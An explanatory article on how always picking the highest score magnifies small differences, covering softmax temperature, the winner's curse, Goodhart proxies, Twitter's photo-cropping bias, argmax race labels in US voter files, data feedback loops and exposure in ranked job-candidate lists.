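# How hard maximization turns small score differences into extreme behavior

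## How picking the highest score magnifies a small difference

Many automated systems give every option a score, a number that stands for how good the option is, and then take the option with the highest score. Photo software can choose a crop this way, and a language model can choose each next word.

Suppose a news site has two headlines for one story, and a model scores them 0.51 and 0.49. If the site always runs the headline with the higher score, every reader sees the first one. If the site picks a headline at random for each visitor, with probability proportional to score, 51% of readers see the first and 49% see the second. The scores are the same in both cases, so the difference between 51% and 100% comes entirely from the site's selection rule.

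### From scores to choices

The rule that always takes the highest-scoring option goes by the name argmax. Its close relative, the top-k rule, always takes the k options with the highest scores, such as the ten results on a first page. Top-k has the same cliff as argmax, only lower down: the tenth result gets a place on the page and the eleventh, perhaps 0.001 behind, gets none. Drawing a headline for each visitor is a stochastic policy, meaning a rule that gives each option a probability and draws from those probabilities instead of always taking the same option. (Confusingly, language-model engineers also speak of "top-k sampling". As Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, explain, that method discards all but the k most probable words and then draws among the survivors, so it is a stochastic policy and the top-k rule is not.)

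Drawing in proportion to the raw score stops working once scores can be negative. The usual replacement is softmax, which gives option i, with score $s_i$, the probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}.$$

The number T is the temperature, and it sets how strongly the rule favors higher scores. For any two options, the ratio of their probabilities is $e^{\text{gap}/T}$, where the gap is the difference between their scores. With two options 0.01 apart, that gives:

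| Temperature | Leader's probability relative to the other's | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 to 1 | 50.25% |
| 0.1 | 1.1 to 1 | 52.5% |
| 0.01 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| 0.001 | about 22,000 to 1 | 99.995% |

As the temperature approaches zero, softmax becomes argmax, except when options tie exactly for the highest score. Softmax then gives the tied options equal probability however low the temperature goes, while a program running argmax typically picks whichever of them comes first in its list.

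Softmax probabilities depend only on the gaps between scores divided by the temperature, so the effect of a given temperature depends on the scale of the scores. At a temperature of 0.1, softmax almost always picks the highest score when scores differ by whole points, but picks almost uniformly at random when they differ by hundredths. For this reason, *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (Bakshi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) divides the scores by their spread before applying softmax.

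Argmax also jumps where softmax changes smoothly. If the second headline's score rises gradually from 0.49 to 0.511, its share under argmax stays at zero until it passes the top score, then jumps to 100%. Soloff, Barber and Willett (2025) point out in *Building a stable classifier with the inflated argmax* that making the scores more stable does not fix this. Deleting one training example can barely change the probabilities a learning method produces and still flip the label that argmax picks. Their alternative returns the set of all labels that a small change to the scores could put clearly in front. When one label is already well ahead, the set contains only that label.

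Rounding error in a computer can change which word scores highest. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had language models answer test questions using argmax, which picks the highest-scoring word at every step. They changed only the type and number of graphics chips and how many questions the chips processed at once. These changes wouldn't matter in exact arithmetic, but they can alter the order in which a chip adds numbers, which affects the rounding. Two runs on one question matched until the first chose "know" over "have", by 49.75% to 43.91%, and the second chose "have" over "know", by 46.65% to 46.64%. The answers then continued differently because every later word depends on the earlier ones. For one reasoning model, accuracy on a mathematics competition test varied across twelve hardware settings with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points.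 The variation vanished under more precise 32-bit arithmetic.

Khan and Navin Kumar R (2026), in *Vega-Fafnir*, counted how often this happens, though only for small models on one graphics card. Three changes that should make no mathematical difference each altered the text for 60% to 69% of 150 prompts, while a plain rerun altered none. In all 296 pooled cases, the text first diverged at a near-tie, where the most probable word was at most about 1.45 times as probable as the runner-up. Around 11% of word positions were that close. An answer of 125 words or word pieces therefore contains more than a dozen near-ties, and a different choice at any one of them is enough to change the text.

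### Concentration and tail selection

Picking the highest score can produce two kinds of extreme result, and confusing them leads people to the wrong remedy. In concentration, a slightly better option receives all or nearly all of whatever is being shared out, as in the headlines example. This needs only two options and happens even if the scores are perfectly accurate. In tail selection, the chosen option has an unusually high score, which may no longer reflect how good the option is. This requires a search over many options, and it does damage only if the scores contain some error.

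If 1,000 options are equally good and their scores differ only through random error with standard deviation 1, argmax picks an option whose score is, on average, about 3.24 too high. Drawing evenly from the top ten instead spreads the selection over more options, which removes much of the concentration, but the average overestimate only falls to about 2.65. *How much does your data exploration overfit?* (Russo and Zou, 2016) proves more generally that, with m options and errors of standard deviation σ, the expected overestimate is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln m}$, and that drawing at random from the top $m_0$ lowers this bound only to $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(m/m_0)}$.

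The standard correction for tail selection is to move every score toward the average. If all the scores are equally noisy, this doesn't change their order, so argmax still gives everything to the same option.

### The winner's curse

The 3.24 is the average value of the largest of 1,000 numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With 10 draws, the largest is about 1.5 on average, and with 100 it is about 2.5. Each tenfold increase in the number of draws raises this average by less than the one before, but the average never stops growing.

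When equally good options are scored with some error, the option with the largest upward error wins, and its score overstates its value by that amount. This is the winner's curse: the highest-scoring option tends to be worse than its score indicates, because selection favors errors that raise the score. The name comes from bidding, where the contractor who wins with the lowest bid has quite likely underestimated the cost. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the same thing happens to anyone who ranks options by estimated value and takes the best, even if every estimate is unbiased.

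The proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) compares the winner with the option that is truly best. The winner's score is at least as high as the best option's score, or it would not have won, and its worth is at most the best option's worth. So the winner's score exceeds its worth by at least as much as the best option's score exceeds its own. That second amount averages zero because the estimates are unbiased, so on average the winner's score is at least as high as its worth.

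The winner's score is most inflated when the options are equally good. Smith and Winkler also simulated three options whose true values sit a fixed distance apart, with estimates of standard deviation 1. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) fixes an error in their published figures, and the numbers here are the corrected ones. With no distance between the options, the winner's score is 0.85 too high on average. At a distance of 1, argmax picks the best option 73% of the time and the average overestimate is still 0.54, where the original paper had 0.22. At a distance of 3, it picks the best option 98% of the time and the overestimate falls to 0.07. Errors that the options share also do less harm, because a mistaken assumption that raises every score by the same amount doesn't change which option wins.

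In real searches, the options' scores usually differ because of both worth and error. Suppose each score is the option's worth plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. On average, half of the winner's lead over the average option is then error, because worth and error vary equally and are added with equal weight. With ten options, and a standard deviation of 1 for both worth and error, the winner's score is on average about 2.2 above the mean, of which 1.1 is worth and 1.1 is error. More generally, the fraction of the lead that is real equals, on average, the variance of worth divided by the variance of the score. If the error has a quarter of the variance of worth, four fifths of the lead is real.

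*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured the effect in language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a model wrote four new versions of its instructions, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current version on a small set of test questions, which stayed the same every round. At the end, the score on those questions exceeded accuracy on fresh questions by 13 to 20 percentage points when the set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. A longer test costs more, but it reduces the error in each score, which is a more direct fix than changing the selection rule. In this study, the larger set consistently made the scores more realistic, but it improved accuracy on fresh questions in only one of the two tasks compared.

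The same effect can occur in public rankings. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by asking people which of two anonymous answers they prefer, and for a time it let some companies test several versions in private and publish only the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports a test in which two identical copies of one model scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points each way, so the 17-point gap could easily be due to chance. But a company that published only the higher-scoring copy would have moved up the ranking without having a better model.

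The option with the highest score can be the best choice even when its score is inflated. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, argues that the person choosing may be doing as well as anyone could, and that the mistake is believing the winner's score. *Valuing Winners* (2026) makes the point formally for randomized experiments, showing that the loss from a choice depends on which option one picks, not on its estimate. In the equal-variance example above, the top scorer is still the best bet, but it is only half as far ahead as it appears.

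That comfort depends on the scores being equally reliable. Suppose worth has mean 0 and variance 1. Option A scores 2.0 with an error variance of 1, and option B scores 1.5 with an error variance of 0.25. Marking each score down according to its reliability gives A an expected worth of 1.0 and B an expected worth of 1.2. Argmax on the raw scores therefore picks A, even though B has the higher expected worth. Smith and Winkler recommend making this kind of Bayesian adjustment before choosing, but it requires knowing the variances.

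### Small group leads in the tail

Selecting from the tail also magnifies small differences between groups, even when the scores contain no error. If two equally large groups have normally distributed scores with the same spread, but group A's average is 0.1 standard deviations higher than group B's, a random member of A outscores a random member of B only about 53% of the time. Among people who score above B's average, A outnumbers B by 1.08 to 1. The ratio rises to about 1.26 to 1 among those more than two standard deviations above B's average, and to about 1.5 to 1 among those more than four above it. A top-k rule with a small k selects from this far tail.

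The arithmetic is the same whether the 0.1 is a real difference or a measurement error. If a scoring model underrates group B by a tenth of a standard deviation, a strict cutoff produces a shortlist that visibly favors group A, and readers can't tell from the shortlist alone whether the difference is real. The ratios also depend heavily on the assumption that both groups have equal spread. Far out in the tail, spread can matter more than the average. If the groups have the same average but A's spread is 10% wider, A outnumbers B by more than 4 to 1 above four standard deviations.

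### Proxies, and how far a rule moves from its starting point

So far the error has been random noise, but often the score measures something other than the goal, or only part of it. A proxy is a score that people use in place of their real goal. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) gives the example of citations, which committees count because nobody can compute how good a scientist is. A reward model, which scores a language model's answers in place of a human judge, is also a proxy.

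El-Mhamdi and Hoang treat the proxy as the goal plus a discrepancy. The effect of stricter selection then depends on how often the discrepancy is very large. If goal and discrepancy are both normally distributed, the correlation between them weakens among the top scorers, but very slowly, and strict selection stays mostly harmless. If huge discrepancies are more common than huge values of the goal, the highest scores come mostly from discrepancy, and among the top scorers a higher score can go with a worse result. They suggest that for such heavy-tailed discrepancies, even a correlation of 0.9 between proxy and goal may not justify selecting much more strictly than the top half. This result rests on their assumptions about the tails, which few people who use a proxy have checked.

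Their main results assume that the discrepancy has nothing to do with the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops that assumption and finds cases in which pushing the proxy ever higher drives the goal toward zero. Maximizing can also fail when the model is accurate on average. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs such a model from a properly randomized experiment. The model predicts a value for its top-ranked option that is close to the best truly achievable value, but that option's true value is zero. The model is wrong only in a region with little data, and maximizing picks an option from that region.

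This makes it useful to know how far a selection rule has moved from ordinary behavior, or the base distribution. The base distribution is the probability of each option before anyone selects by score. If the news site showed each headline to half its visitors before it had any scores, its base distribution is 50/50. For language models, it is usually called the reference model, meaning the model before the selection or training in question.

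Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For new probabilities $p_i$ and base probabilities $q_i$ it is $\sum_i p_i \ln(p_i/q_i)$, which is zero when nothing has changed. Moving the headline probabilities from 50/50 to 51/49 gives a KL divergence of 0.0002. Moving them to 100/0, as argmax does, gives 0.69, which is more than 3,000 times as large, even though the scores justify only a slight preference in both cases.

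### When taking the highest score is right

Argmax is the correct rule for a single choice when the scores are accurate and only the total score counts. The expected score from choosing at random is a weighted average of the options' scores, which cannot exceed the highest score. Icard's *Why Be Random?* describes the standard Bayesian view of decisions, under which flipping a coin is permissible only when the options look equally attractive.

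Picking the highest score can still be the best choice when the scores are fairly noisy. *Invidious Comparisons* (2020) recounts a result that Bahadur published in 1950. Someone has sample averages from several populations, all measured with the same precision, and wants to choose the population with the highest true mean. Among rules that treat the populations impartially, choosing only the one with the highest sample average is always best. For this goal, it is worse to test first whether the differences are significant and split the choice among several populations if they are not, although many people's instinct is to split near-ties.

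The average score lost by choosing randomly depends on how many options there are. Proportional drawing gives the news site an average score of 0.5002 instead of 0.51, a loss of less than 0.01. A bound from Bakshi and colleagues implies that softmax over n options loses at most $T \ln n$ in expected score, where $T$ is the temperature. At a temperature of 0.1, that limit is 0.07 for two options and 0.69 for a thousand, because a thousand mediocre options can together receive much of the probability. Russo and Zou simulated making 100 picks when 1,000 valuable options were mixed in among 100,000 worthless ones. Softmax selection always gave less inflated scores than taking the top 100, but it also found fewer valuable options when those options stood out only moderately.

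The news site meets the conditions for argmax if it must print one headline, once, and trusts the model. Online, it chooses again for every visitor, and if it never shows the second headline, it can't collect the clicks that would show whether 0.49 was too low. The remaining condition, that only the total matters, is reasonable for headlines, but job applicants have a stake in who is chosen. If every employer buys the same software, an applicant who scores 0.49 loses every time to one who scores 0.51.

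## One answer per item: Twitter's photo crops and race labels in US voter files

In September 2020, Twitter users began posting very tall images with one face at the top, another at the bottom and white space between them. The best-known image paired Barack Obama with Mitch McConnell, then the Senate majority leader. Twitter's preview had room for only one face, and users complained that it kept showing the lighter-skinned one.

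### How Twitter's cropper chose a face

Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) explains that the company introduced its cropping system for photo previews in 2018 to make photo sizes more consistent and let people see more tweets at a glance. A model trained on eye-tracking data gave each point of a photo a saliency score, which predicted how strongly that point would draw a viewer's attention. The software then applied argmax to these scores, centering the crop on the single highest-scoring point and shifting it only as far as needed to stay inside the picture.

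Twitter had tested the system for bias before launching it. According to Twitter's *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020), staff joined two faces from different demographic groups into one image, noted which face held the highest-scoring point, and repeated this 200 times for each pair of groups. They found no racial or gender bias. But 200 trials can easily miss a moderate preference, because even if the model had none, one group could win anywhere from about 43% to 57% of them by chance.

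In *Image Cropping on Twitter*, Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021) ran a much larger version of the test from inside the company. They took celebrity photos from Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia, and sorted them into Black women, Black men, White women and White men. For each of the six pairs of groups, they drew one photo at random from each group, placed the two side by side, and recorded which photo contained the highest-scoring point. They did this 10,000 times per pair, which reduced the margin of error to about one percentage point.

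The highest point fell on the White woman's photo rather than the Black man's in 63.5% of draws. Overall, women won against men 58% of the time and White people won against Black people 54% of the time. White women won against Black women 57% of the time, a wider race gap than among men, where the White man won 52% of the time.

Yee and colleagues then scored each photo separately and compared the two highest scores. Women were still favored over men, but the preference for White women over Black women shrank, and among men the preference reversed to favor Black men. So part of the race gap came from putting the photos next to each other. Contrast may be one reason, though Yee and colleagues call this explanation speculative. Most of the photos had dark backgrounds, against which lighter skin stands out. When a Twitter user informally tested photos with white backgrounds, Black faces were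 selected more often.

*Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*, an outside audit by Prabhu, Whaley and Birhane, found much larger gaps. It used standardized portraits with controlled lighting and neutral expressions, arranged in the tall format of the Obama–McConnell image. Twitter's cropper kept the White woman over the Black man in 448 of 500 images. Apple's saliency model, given the same kind of images, kept the Black man in 389 of 500. The audit also found that changing the background, lighting or proportions of the images could radically change whom the cropper kept. No single percentage therefore describes how biased the cropper was, and the 63.5% figure applies only to one set of photos in one layout.

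### What "argmax bias" means, and what nobody measured

Always taking the top-scoring output can amplify a small difference between people, an effect Yee and colleagues named "argmax bias." They note that in photos of several people, the saliency scores of different faces usually differ only slightly. In their example, a group photo of AI researchers, the top and bottom halves score almost the same. The crop lands on the bottom half because the highest-scoring point is there, but using the second-highest would have moved it to the top.

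Repetition makes this worse. Everyone who uploads the same photo gets the same crop, and a few photos on a social network get shared far more than the rest. If a photo of two people goes viral, one of them may appear in millions of previews and the other in none. Yee and colleagues also theorize that viewers who only ever see one crop may assume it shows who mattered in the picture, which user studies could test.

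They did not measure how much argmax added to the disparities they found, and left that to later work. The 63.5% figure doesn't isolate argmax's effect, because it reflects both the model's scores and the rule applied to them. Measuring that effect would require comparing how often each group was chosen for the crop with its photos' share of the total saliency.

One of their results suggests that using only the maximum score mattered. Women's photos tended to have higher maximum scores than men's, but their median scores showed no such difference. The crop depends on the highest-scoring of a photo's many points, so a photo with more varied scores can win the crop even when its typical point is no more eye-catching.

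Tail selection also explains some crops that users had blamed on a "male gaze", in which the preview showed a woman's body and cut off her head. In Yee and colleagues' sample of 100 photos of each gender, about three crops per hundred missed the head, usually because a jersey number or badge scored higher than the face. Prabhu and colleagues collected 336 full-length photos of women at red-carpet events, where sponsors' logos in the background make such distractions common, and 138 of Twitter's crops (41%) had the problem. The researchers then replaced Twitter's saliency scores with Apple's but still centered the crop on the highest-scoring point, and the problem disappeared from all 336.

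If two faces deserve equal attention, even a more accurate score will put one slightly ahead, and a crop with room for only one face will leave the other out.

### Six ways to crop a photo

Yee and colleagues compared argmax with five alternatives:

| Approach | Who decides | Risk when several points score almost equally | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop around the highest-scoring point | Software | High | Slight score differences can turn into systematic ones |
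| Draw the center at random, in proportion to saliency | Software | Reduced | The same photo can get different crops, some of them on a dull spot |
| Use the average position of the salient points | Software | Reduced | With a face on each side, the crop can land on the gap between them |
| Offer the user the k highest points | Software and user | Greatly reduced | More work for the user, and all k points may be poor |
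| Let the user mark the center | User | None | Every user has to choose, including those who don't care |
| Don't crop | User, since the photo appears as uploaded | None | Very long or wide images shrink or need padding |

Random drawing is the stochastic policy from the headlines example. Over many previews it would show both faces, though users couldn't predict the crops. But Yee and colleagues doubted that equal rates would solve the problem. Cropping someone out of a picture means something different if the caption is about software engineers than if it is about criminals, and a saliency model doesn't use the caption. They recommended giving the cropping decision back to users.

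In March 2021 Twitter began testing previews that showed photos of standard proportions in full. In May it released them to everyone and also began showing people writing a tweet how their photo would appear. The company concluded that "how to crop an image is a decision best made by people".

Showing the whole photo removed the need to choose between faces, which was possible because a phone screen has room for it. That solution isn't available for a database with one field for each voter's race, because the field holds only one answer.

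### Race labels for 261 million voters

Political campaigns and researchers in the United States often want to know voters' race, for example to send targeted reminders to vote or to check whether a voter ID law affects some groups more than others. Many states don't record it, so companies estimate it from information such as names and addresses. *Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction* (Dong, Schein and colleagues, 2024) studied a widely used commercial file from TargetSmart, which covers about 261.5 million voters. For each voter, the file gives a probability for each of five groups (African-American, Asian, Caucasian, Hispanic and Native American) and a single label. With few exceptions, the label is the group with the highest probability.

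North Carolina also asks voters to state their race, so the labels there could be checked against their answers. Of the 6.4 million voters in the comparison, 1,447,516 described themselves as African-American. The count from the argmax labels was 28.2% lower, a difference of about 408,000 people.

Dong and colleagues split this undercount into two parts. Adding up everyone's probability of being African-American gives the model's expected number of African-American voters. That sum was already 16.3% too low (about 236,000 people) because the model was miscalibrated. At every level of predicted probability, more voters were African-American than predicted. Turning the probabilities into labels with argmax removed another 11.9% (about 172,000 people).

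All three figures are shares of the self-reported African-American count. The paper's abstract describes the 28.2 as percentage points, which could be misread to mean that more than a quarter of the electorate was mislabeled. As a share of all voters in the comparison, African-Americans fell from 22.7% to about 16%.

Argmax labels also undercounted the other minorities in North Carolina, by 14.9% for Hispanic, 20.1% for Asian and 32.8% for Native American voters, and overcounted White voters by 10.1%. Most states have no self-reported data, so Dong and colleagues compared the labels there with the model's own probabilities. Argmax reduced the count of voters of color in 48 of the 50 states, but not in Hawaii, New Mexico or Washington, DC. It inflated the largest group everywhere except New Mexico, including Asian voters in Hawaii and African-American voters in DC.

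The same thing happens on a smaller scale. These models use addresses, so a Black voter in a mostly White county gets a higher probability of being White than someone with the same name in a mostly Black county. Argmax then labels many of these voters "White". In parts of North Carolina, almost everyone received that label. An audit for discrimination that relied on these labels would therefore be weakest where minority voters are most isolated.

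### Why accurate probabilities can still give the wrong totals

Miscalibration caused more than half of the North Carolina undercount, but Dong and colleagues prove that good calibration isn't enough to prevent an undercount.

Suppose each of 100 people has a 70% chance of belonging to group A and a 30% chance of belonging to group B. A model that gives everyone exactly those probabilities is perfectly calibrated, meaning that 70% of the people to whom it gives a 70% chance of being in A are in A. Argmax labels all 100 people A, so group B disappears from the labels, although it has about 30 members. Yet argmax is the right rule for getting as many labels correct as possible. It gets about 70 right, and no other rule would do better on average, because nothing distinguishes the members of B from the members of A.

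According to the theorem, when a model is calibrated, argmax can inflate a group's share by at most the model's average error, which is the probability the model gives, on average, to groups a person doesn't belong to. In the example, the model puts 30% on the wrong group for the 70 members of A and 70% on the wrong group for the 30 members of B. The average error is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, so the inflation of 0.30 is within the limit.

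If someone's most likely group has probability p, an argmax label counts that person as a full member, which inflates the group's expected count by 1 − p. The model's expected error on the same person is at least 1 − p, so summed over everyone, the inflation can't exceed the error. With perfect information, p is 1 for everybody and both quantities are zero. They are also equal, at 0.5 per person, if there are two groups, everyone's chances are 50/50 and ties go to A.

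So better information reduces the worst possible distortion, but only perfect information guarantees none. In balanced populations, the errors can cancel out. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (Leino, Black and colleagues, 2018) had already shown this for a simplified problem with two classes and normally distributed features. The best possible classifier predicted each class half the time when the classes were the same size, but when one class made up three quarters of the examples and the features gave little information about the class, it predicted the larger class almost every time. The paper also pointed out that correcting this distortion in the best possible classifier must make it less accurate.

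A cutoff can therefore create a large gap between two groups that hardly differ. Plecko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, imagine a company that has hired 49% of its female applicants and 51% of its male applicants, and then trains software to predict hiring from gender alone. With a cutoff at 50%, the software rejects every woman and accepts every man. Past hiring accounts for 2 percentage points of the resulting 100-point gap, and the cutoff accounts for the other 98. A cutoff can also hide a gap. If the past rates had been 60% and 90%, the software would accept everyone, and its decisions would not show the 30-point difference.

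Plecko and Bareinboim think regulators should treat the two parts separately. If a job requires a qualification that is more common in one group, a court might allow the company to use it without allowing the company's cutoff to magnify the difference. Dong and colleagues' division of the undercount into 16.3 and 11.9 is useful for a similar reason, because the vendor could remove the second part without collecting new data.

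### Four ways to turn probabilities into labels

Unlike the first 100 people, real voters are not all alike. Suppose names and addresses give some information about 100 other people. Sixty of them have a 90% chance of belonging to A, 20 have a 55% chance, and 20 have a 25% chance. The expected number of A members is again 54 + 11 + 5 = 70.

Argmax labels the first two sets of people A, 80 in all, and gets 80 labels right on average.

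A threshold rule assigns a label only when the highest probability is large enough. With a threshold of 80%, it labels the first 60 people A and leaves the other 40 blank. 90% of those labels are right, but the rule labels no one B, even though about six of the 60 people belong to B.

Random sampling draws each person's label according to that person's probabilities. On average it labels the correct number of people A, 70, but only about 72 of its labels are right. Someone with a 90% chance of belonging to A still gets the label B one time in ten.

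Joint matching, the method that Dong and colleagues recommend, first adds up the probabilities to find how many people should get each label, here 70 and 30. It then searches, with no need for randomness, for the assignment that produces those totals with the most labels expected to be right. In the example, it changes ten of the people with a 55% chance of being A from A to B. Each change lowers the chance of a correct label from 55% to 45%, so together they lower the expected number of correct labels by one, to 79.

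The pattern was the same in the North Carolina file. The last column of the table adds up the differences between each group's share of the labels and its self-reported share.

| Rule | Labeled A in the example | Correct in the example | Correct in North Carolina | Total error in group shares, North Carolina |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argmax | 80 of 100 | 80% | 84.4% | 15.0 points |
| Threshold at 80% | 60 of the 60 labeled | 90% of those labeled | 92.8% of those labeled | 35.2 points |
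| Random sampling | 70 of 100 on average | 72% | 77.6% | 7.4 points |
| Joint matching | 70 of 100 | 79% | 84.1% | 7.4 points |

The threshold rule left 32% of North Carolina voters without a label and distorted the group shares more than twice as much as argmax. Researchers often use such thresholds because the labels they do assign are more reliable. But the voters who meet the threshold are disproportionately White, so any count based on them is less accurate.

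Matching halved the error in the group shares and lowered accuracy by 0.3 percentage points, or roughly 20,000 more wrong labels among 6.4 million. Sampling produced the same shares but lowered accuracy by nearly 7 points. Both rules reproduce the model's own totals, so neither can correct the model's miscalibration, which accounts for the remaining 7.4 points of error. When Dong and colleagues used the self-reported totals as the target instead, matching removed the error and accuracy stayed at 84.1%. In a state that doesn't ask about race, a census or survey could supply such totals.

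They also tried a compromise that gave most of the weight to individual accuracy and some to the totals. It was right 84.6% of the time, slightly more often than argmax. Argmax is only sure to be the most accurate rule if the probabilities are correct, and this model's probabilities were too low for African-Americans. The compromise labeled more people as African-American, which happened to correct part of that error.

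How much accuracy matching loses depends on the data. It lost little in my second example of 100 people because 20 of them had nearly tied scores.

Each of the first 100 people had a 70% chance of belonging to A, and matching would have to relabel 30 of them even though each more likely belonged to A. Accuracy would fall from 70% to 58%, the same as with random sampling.

As a check, Dong and colleagues repeated the North Carolina analysis with public data and two published models. Matching lowered accuracy by 2.3 points with one model and 3.8 with the other. With the second model, it also moved the group shares further from the truth, raising the total error from 8.2 to 14.4 points. That model underestimated the number of White voters, so matching aimed for the wrong totals. Argmax had partly offset this error because it inflates the largest group.

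A second theorem concerns rules that label each person without looking at anyone else. Dong and colleagues prove that if the probabilities are correct and the totals matter, then for every such rule except argmax, some joint rule improves accuracy or the totals without making the other worse. But the difference can be very small in a large file. The researchers solved the matching problem for one batch of about 10,000 voters and trained a simple classifier to imitate the solution. The classifier then labeled everyone else one at a time, in effect using adjusted cutoffs, and about 99% of its labels agreed with full matching. A vendor could therefore adopt the method without solving a very large optimization problem.

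Sampling keeps one advantage over matching. Because it follows each person's probabilities, it gives the right expected totals in every subgroup, even ones nobody thought to check, such as drivers of a particular car. Matching guarantees only the totals it is set up to match. Matching the state as a whole tends to place most minority labels in counties where minorities are numerous, which can exaggerate the differences between counties. Dong and colleagues fixed this by matching each county separately, which lowered accuracy to 83.4%, but this method still requires someone to list the subgroups in advance.

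Matching also leaves some labels without a reason. In the example, it changes the labels of 10 of 20 people whom the model can't distinguish, and which 10 may depend on something as arbitrary as file order. This matters little for a statistical count, but it would matter more if the labels determined who received something valuable.

For many purposes it is best to assign no labels. A researcher who wants to know how many African-American voters live in a county can add up the probabilities, and Dong and colleagues recommend doing so whenever possible. This avoids having to pick one label per voter, just as showing the whole photo avoids having to pick one crop. But a campaign deciding whether to send someone a letter still needs a yes or a no.

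### When labels become training data

A distortion in one round of labels can also enter the next, because people publish what models produce and developers train new models on it.

*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) illustrates this with photos of female health workers that don't show whether each woman is a nurse or a doctor. Two thirds of the existing photos are labeled "nurse". A model that always picks the most likely label (argmax) therefore labels every new photo "nurse". Suppose there are 300 labeled photos, 200 of them labeled "nurse", and users add 300 more with the model's labels. The share labeled "nurse" rises from 67% to 83%. If the model instead samples each label according to its probability, it labels about 200 of the new photos "nurse", and the share stays at about 67%.

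Fresh human labels slow the drift. If people label half of the new photos themselves, and do so in the original proportions, the argmax model's data rise to 75% nurses after the first round and can never pass 83%, however many rounds follow. Taori and Hashimoto prove a general limit of this kind. If one round of training shifts a model's bias by at most δ from that of its training data, and each round adds m examples labeled by people and k labeled by the model, the total shift never exceeds

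$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta.$$

The limit is 2δ when people supply half of the new labels and 5δ when they supply a fifth. If a model samples from accurately learned probabilities, δ is close to zero and the limit is also small, but argmax doesn't guarantee a small δ.

They tested this with three kinds of model. The clearest comparison used GPT-2 small, an early language model, to complete sentences taken from the web. In each of 13 rounds, the model's own completions made up 80% of the new training data. One version generated them by nucleus sampling, which draws each word at random from among the most probable ones. The other used beam search, which looks for the most probable text and so approximates argmax. Taori and Hashimoto counted quotation marks because repetitive output tended to contain many of them in this setting. The average per completion rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with sampling and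 from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search, the latter more than their estimate of the formula's limit.

The drift is sometimes in a direction most people would welcome. The share of toxic completions stayed at 14.5% with sampling and fell to 11.5% with beam search, which is further from the 23% in the human-written text.

In a second experiment, a model labeled who was doing what in photos. For activities in which about 70% of the people were women, the first model predicted "female" 90% of the time. After 16 rounds in which a model labeled 80% of the new photos, the rate reached 97%. Labeling half of the new photos by hand reduced it to 95%. For activities done mostly by men, the model came to predict "male" more often.

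The third experiment shows that argmax does not always distort proportions much. An image classifier that always gave its top answer was trained on a set in which half the pictures showed dogs. After 90 rounds with 80% model-made labels, the share of dogs in its predictions had grown by only 0.8 percentage points. Taori and Hashimoto attribute this stability to some classifiers fitting their training examples so closely that they reproduce the variety of the labels. Such a classifier gives similar, ambiguous pictures different labels, in roughly the same proportions as in its training data, so its answers look like random samples even though each one is deterministic.

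To check this explanation, they overtrained GPT-2 small with five times as many passes through the data and kept using beam search. The final count of quotation marks dropped from 5.7 to 0.8, but the model's perplexity on new text, a measure of how poorly it predicts each next word, rose from 32 to 599. Sampling gives the same stability with much less harm to the model's predictions.

Joint matching should also keep overall shares steady, since it reproduces the model's expected totals in every round, though Taori and Hashimoto did not test it. In the health-worker example, it would label 200 of the 300 new photos "nurse", as sampling does on average. But if matching fixed only the overall number of nurses, the labels within one hospital or age group could still drift a little further with each round of training.

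## Job candidates and search results: when rank decides who is seen

An employer who searches a recruitment site for software engineers gets a ranked list of candidates. Most people look at the first few names and skim or skip the rest, a habit known as position bias. A candidate's exposure is the share of users' attention they receive because of their place in the list. *Equity of Attention* (Biega, Gummadi and Weikum, 2018) cites studies of web search in which the top results got most of the clicks, often regardless of their relevance.

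A ranked list can turn small differences in score into large differences in attention, because no two candidates can share a position. This can happen even though the list includes everyone, unlike a photo crop, which can leave one face out completely.

### Six applicants and a gap of 0.03

Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, imagine three men and three women applying for a software engineering job. Each has a relevance score, which is a probability. A score of 0.77 means that 77% of the employers who make this search would find the applicant suitable. The site sorts applicants by relevance. They assume that attention falls with position j as 1/log₂(1 + j), which is standard in research on search engines.

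| Position | Applicant | Relevance | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Man | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Man | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 3 | Man | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 4 | Woman | 0.77 | 0.43 |
| 5 | Woman | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| 6 | Woman | 0.75 | 0.36 |

The men's average exposure is (1.00 + 0.63 + 0.50)/3 = 0.71, and the women's is (0.43 + 0.39 + 0.36)/3 = 0.39. The women therefore get 45% less exposure, although their average relevance is only 0.03 lower. (Singh and Joachims write 30%, which is closer to the difference between the two averages, 0.32, than to the relative gap.) They note that even the 0.03 could come from 3% of employers being biased against women, rather than from any difference in ability.

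The 45% depends on the assumed attention curve. Biega and colleagues also use a steeper curve, which they say closely follows earlier measurements. On that curve, attention halves at each position and stops after the fifth, and the women would get 89% less exposure than the men. A site can estimate its own curve by moving results around and watching what people click.

### Why sites sort by relevance anyway

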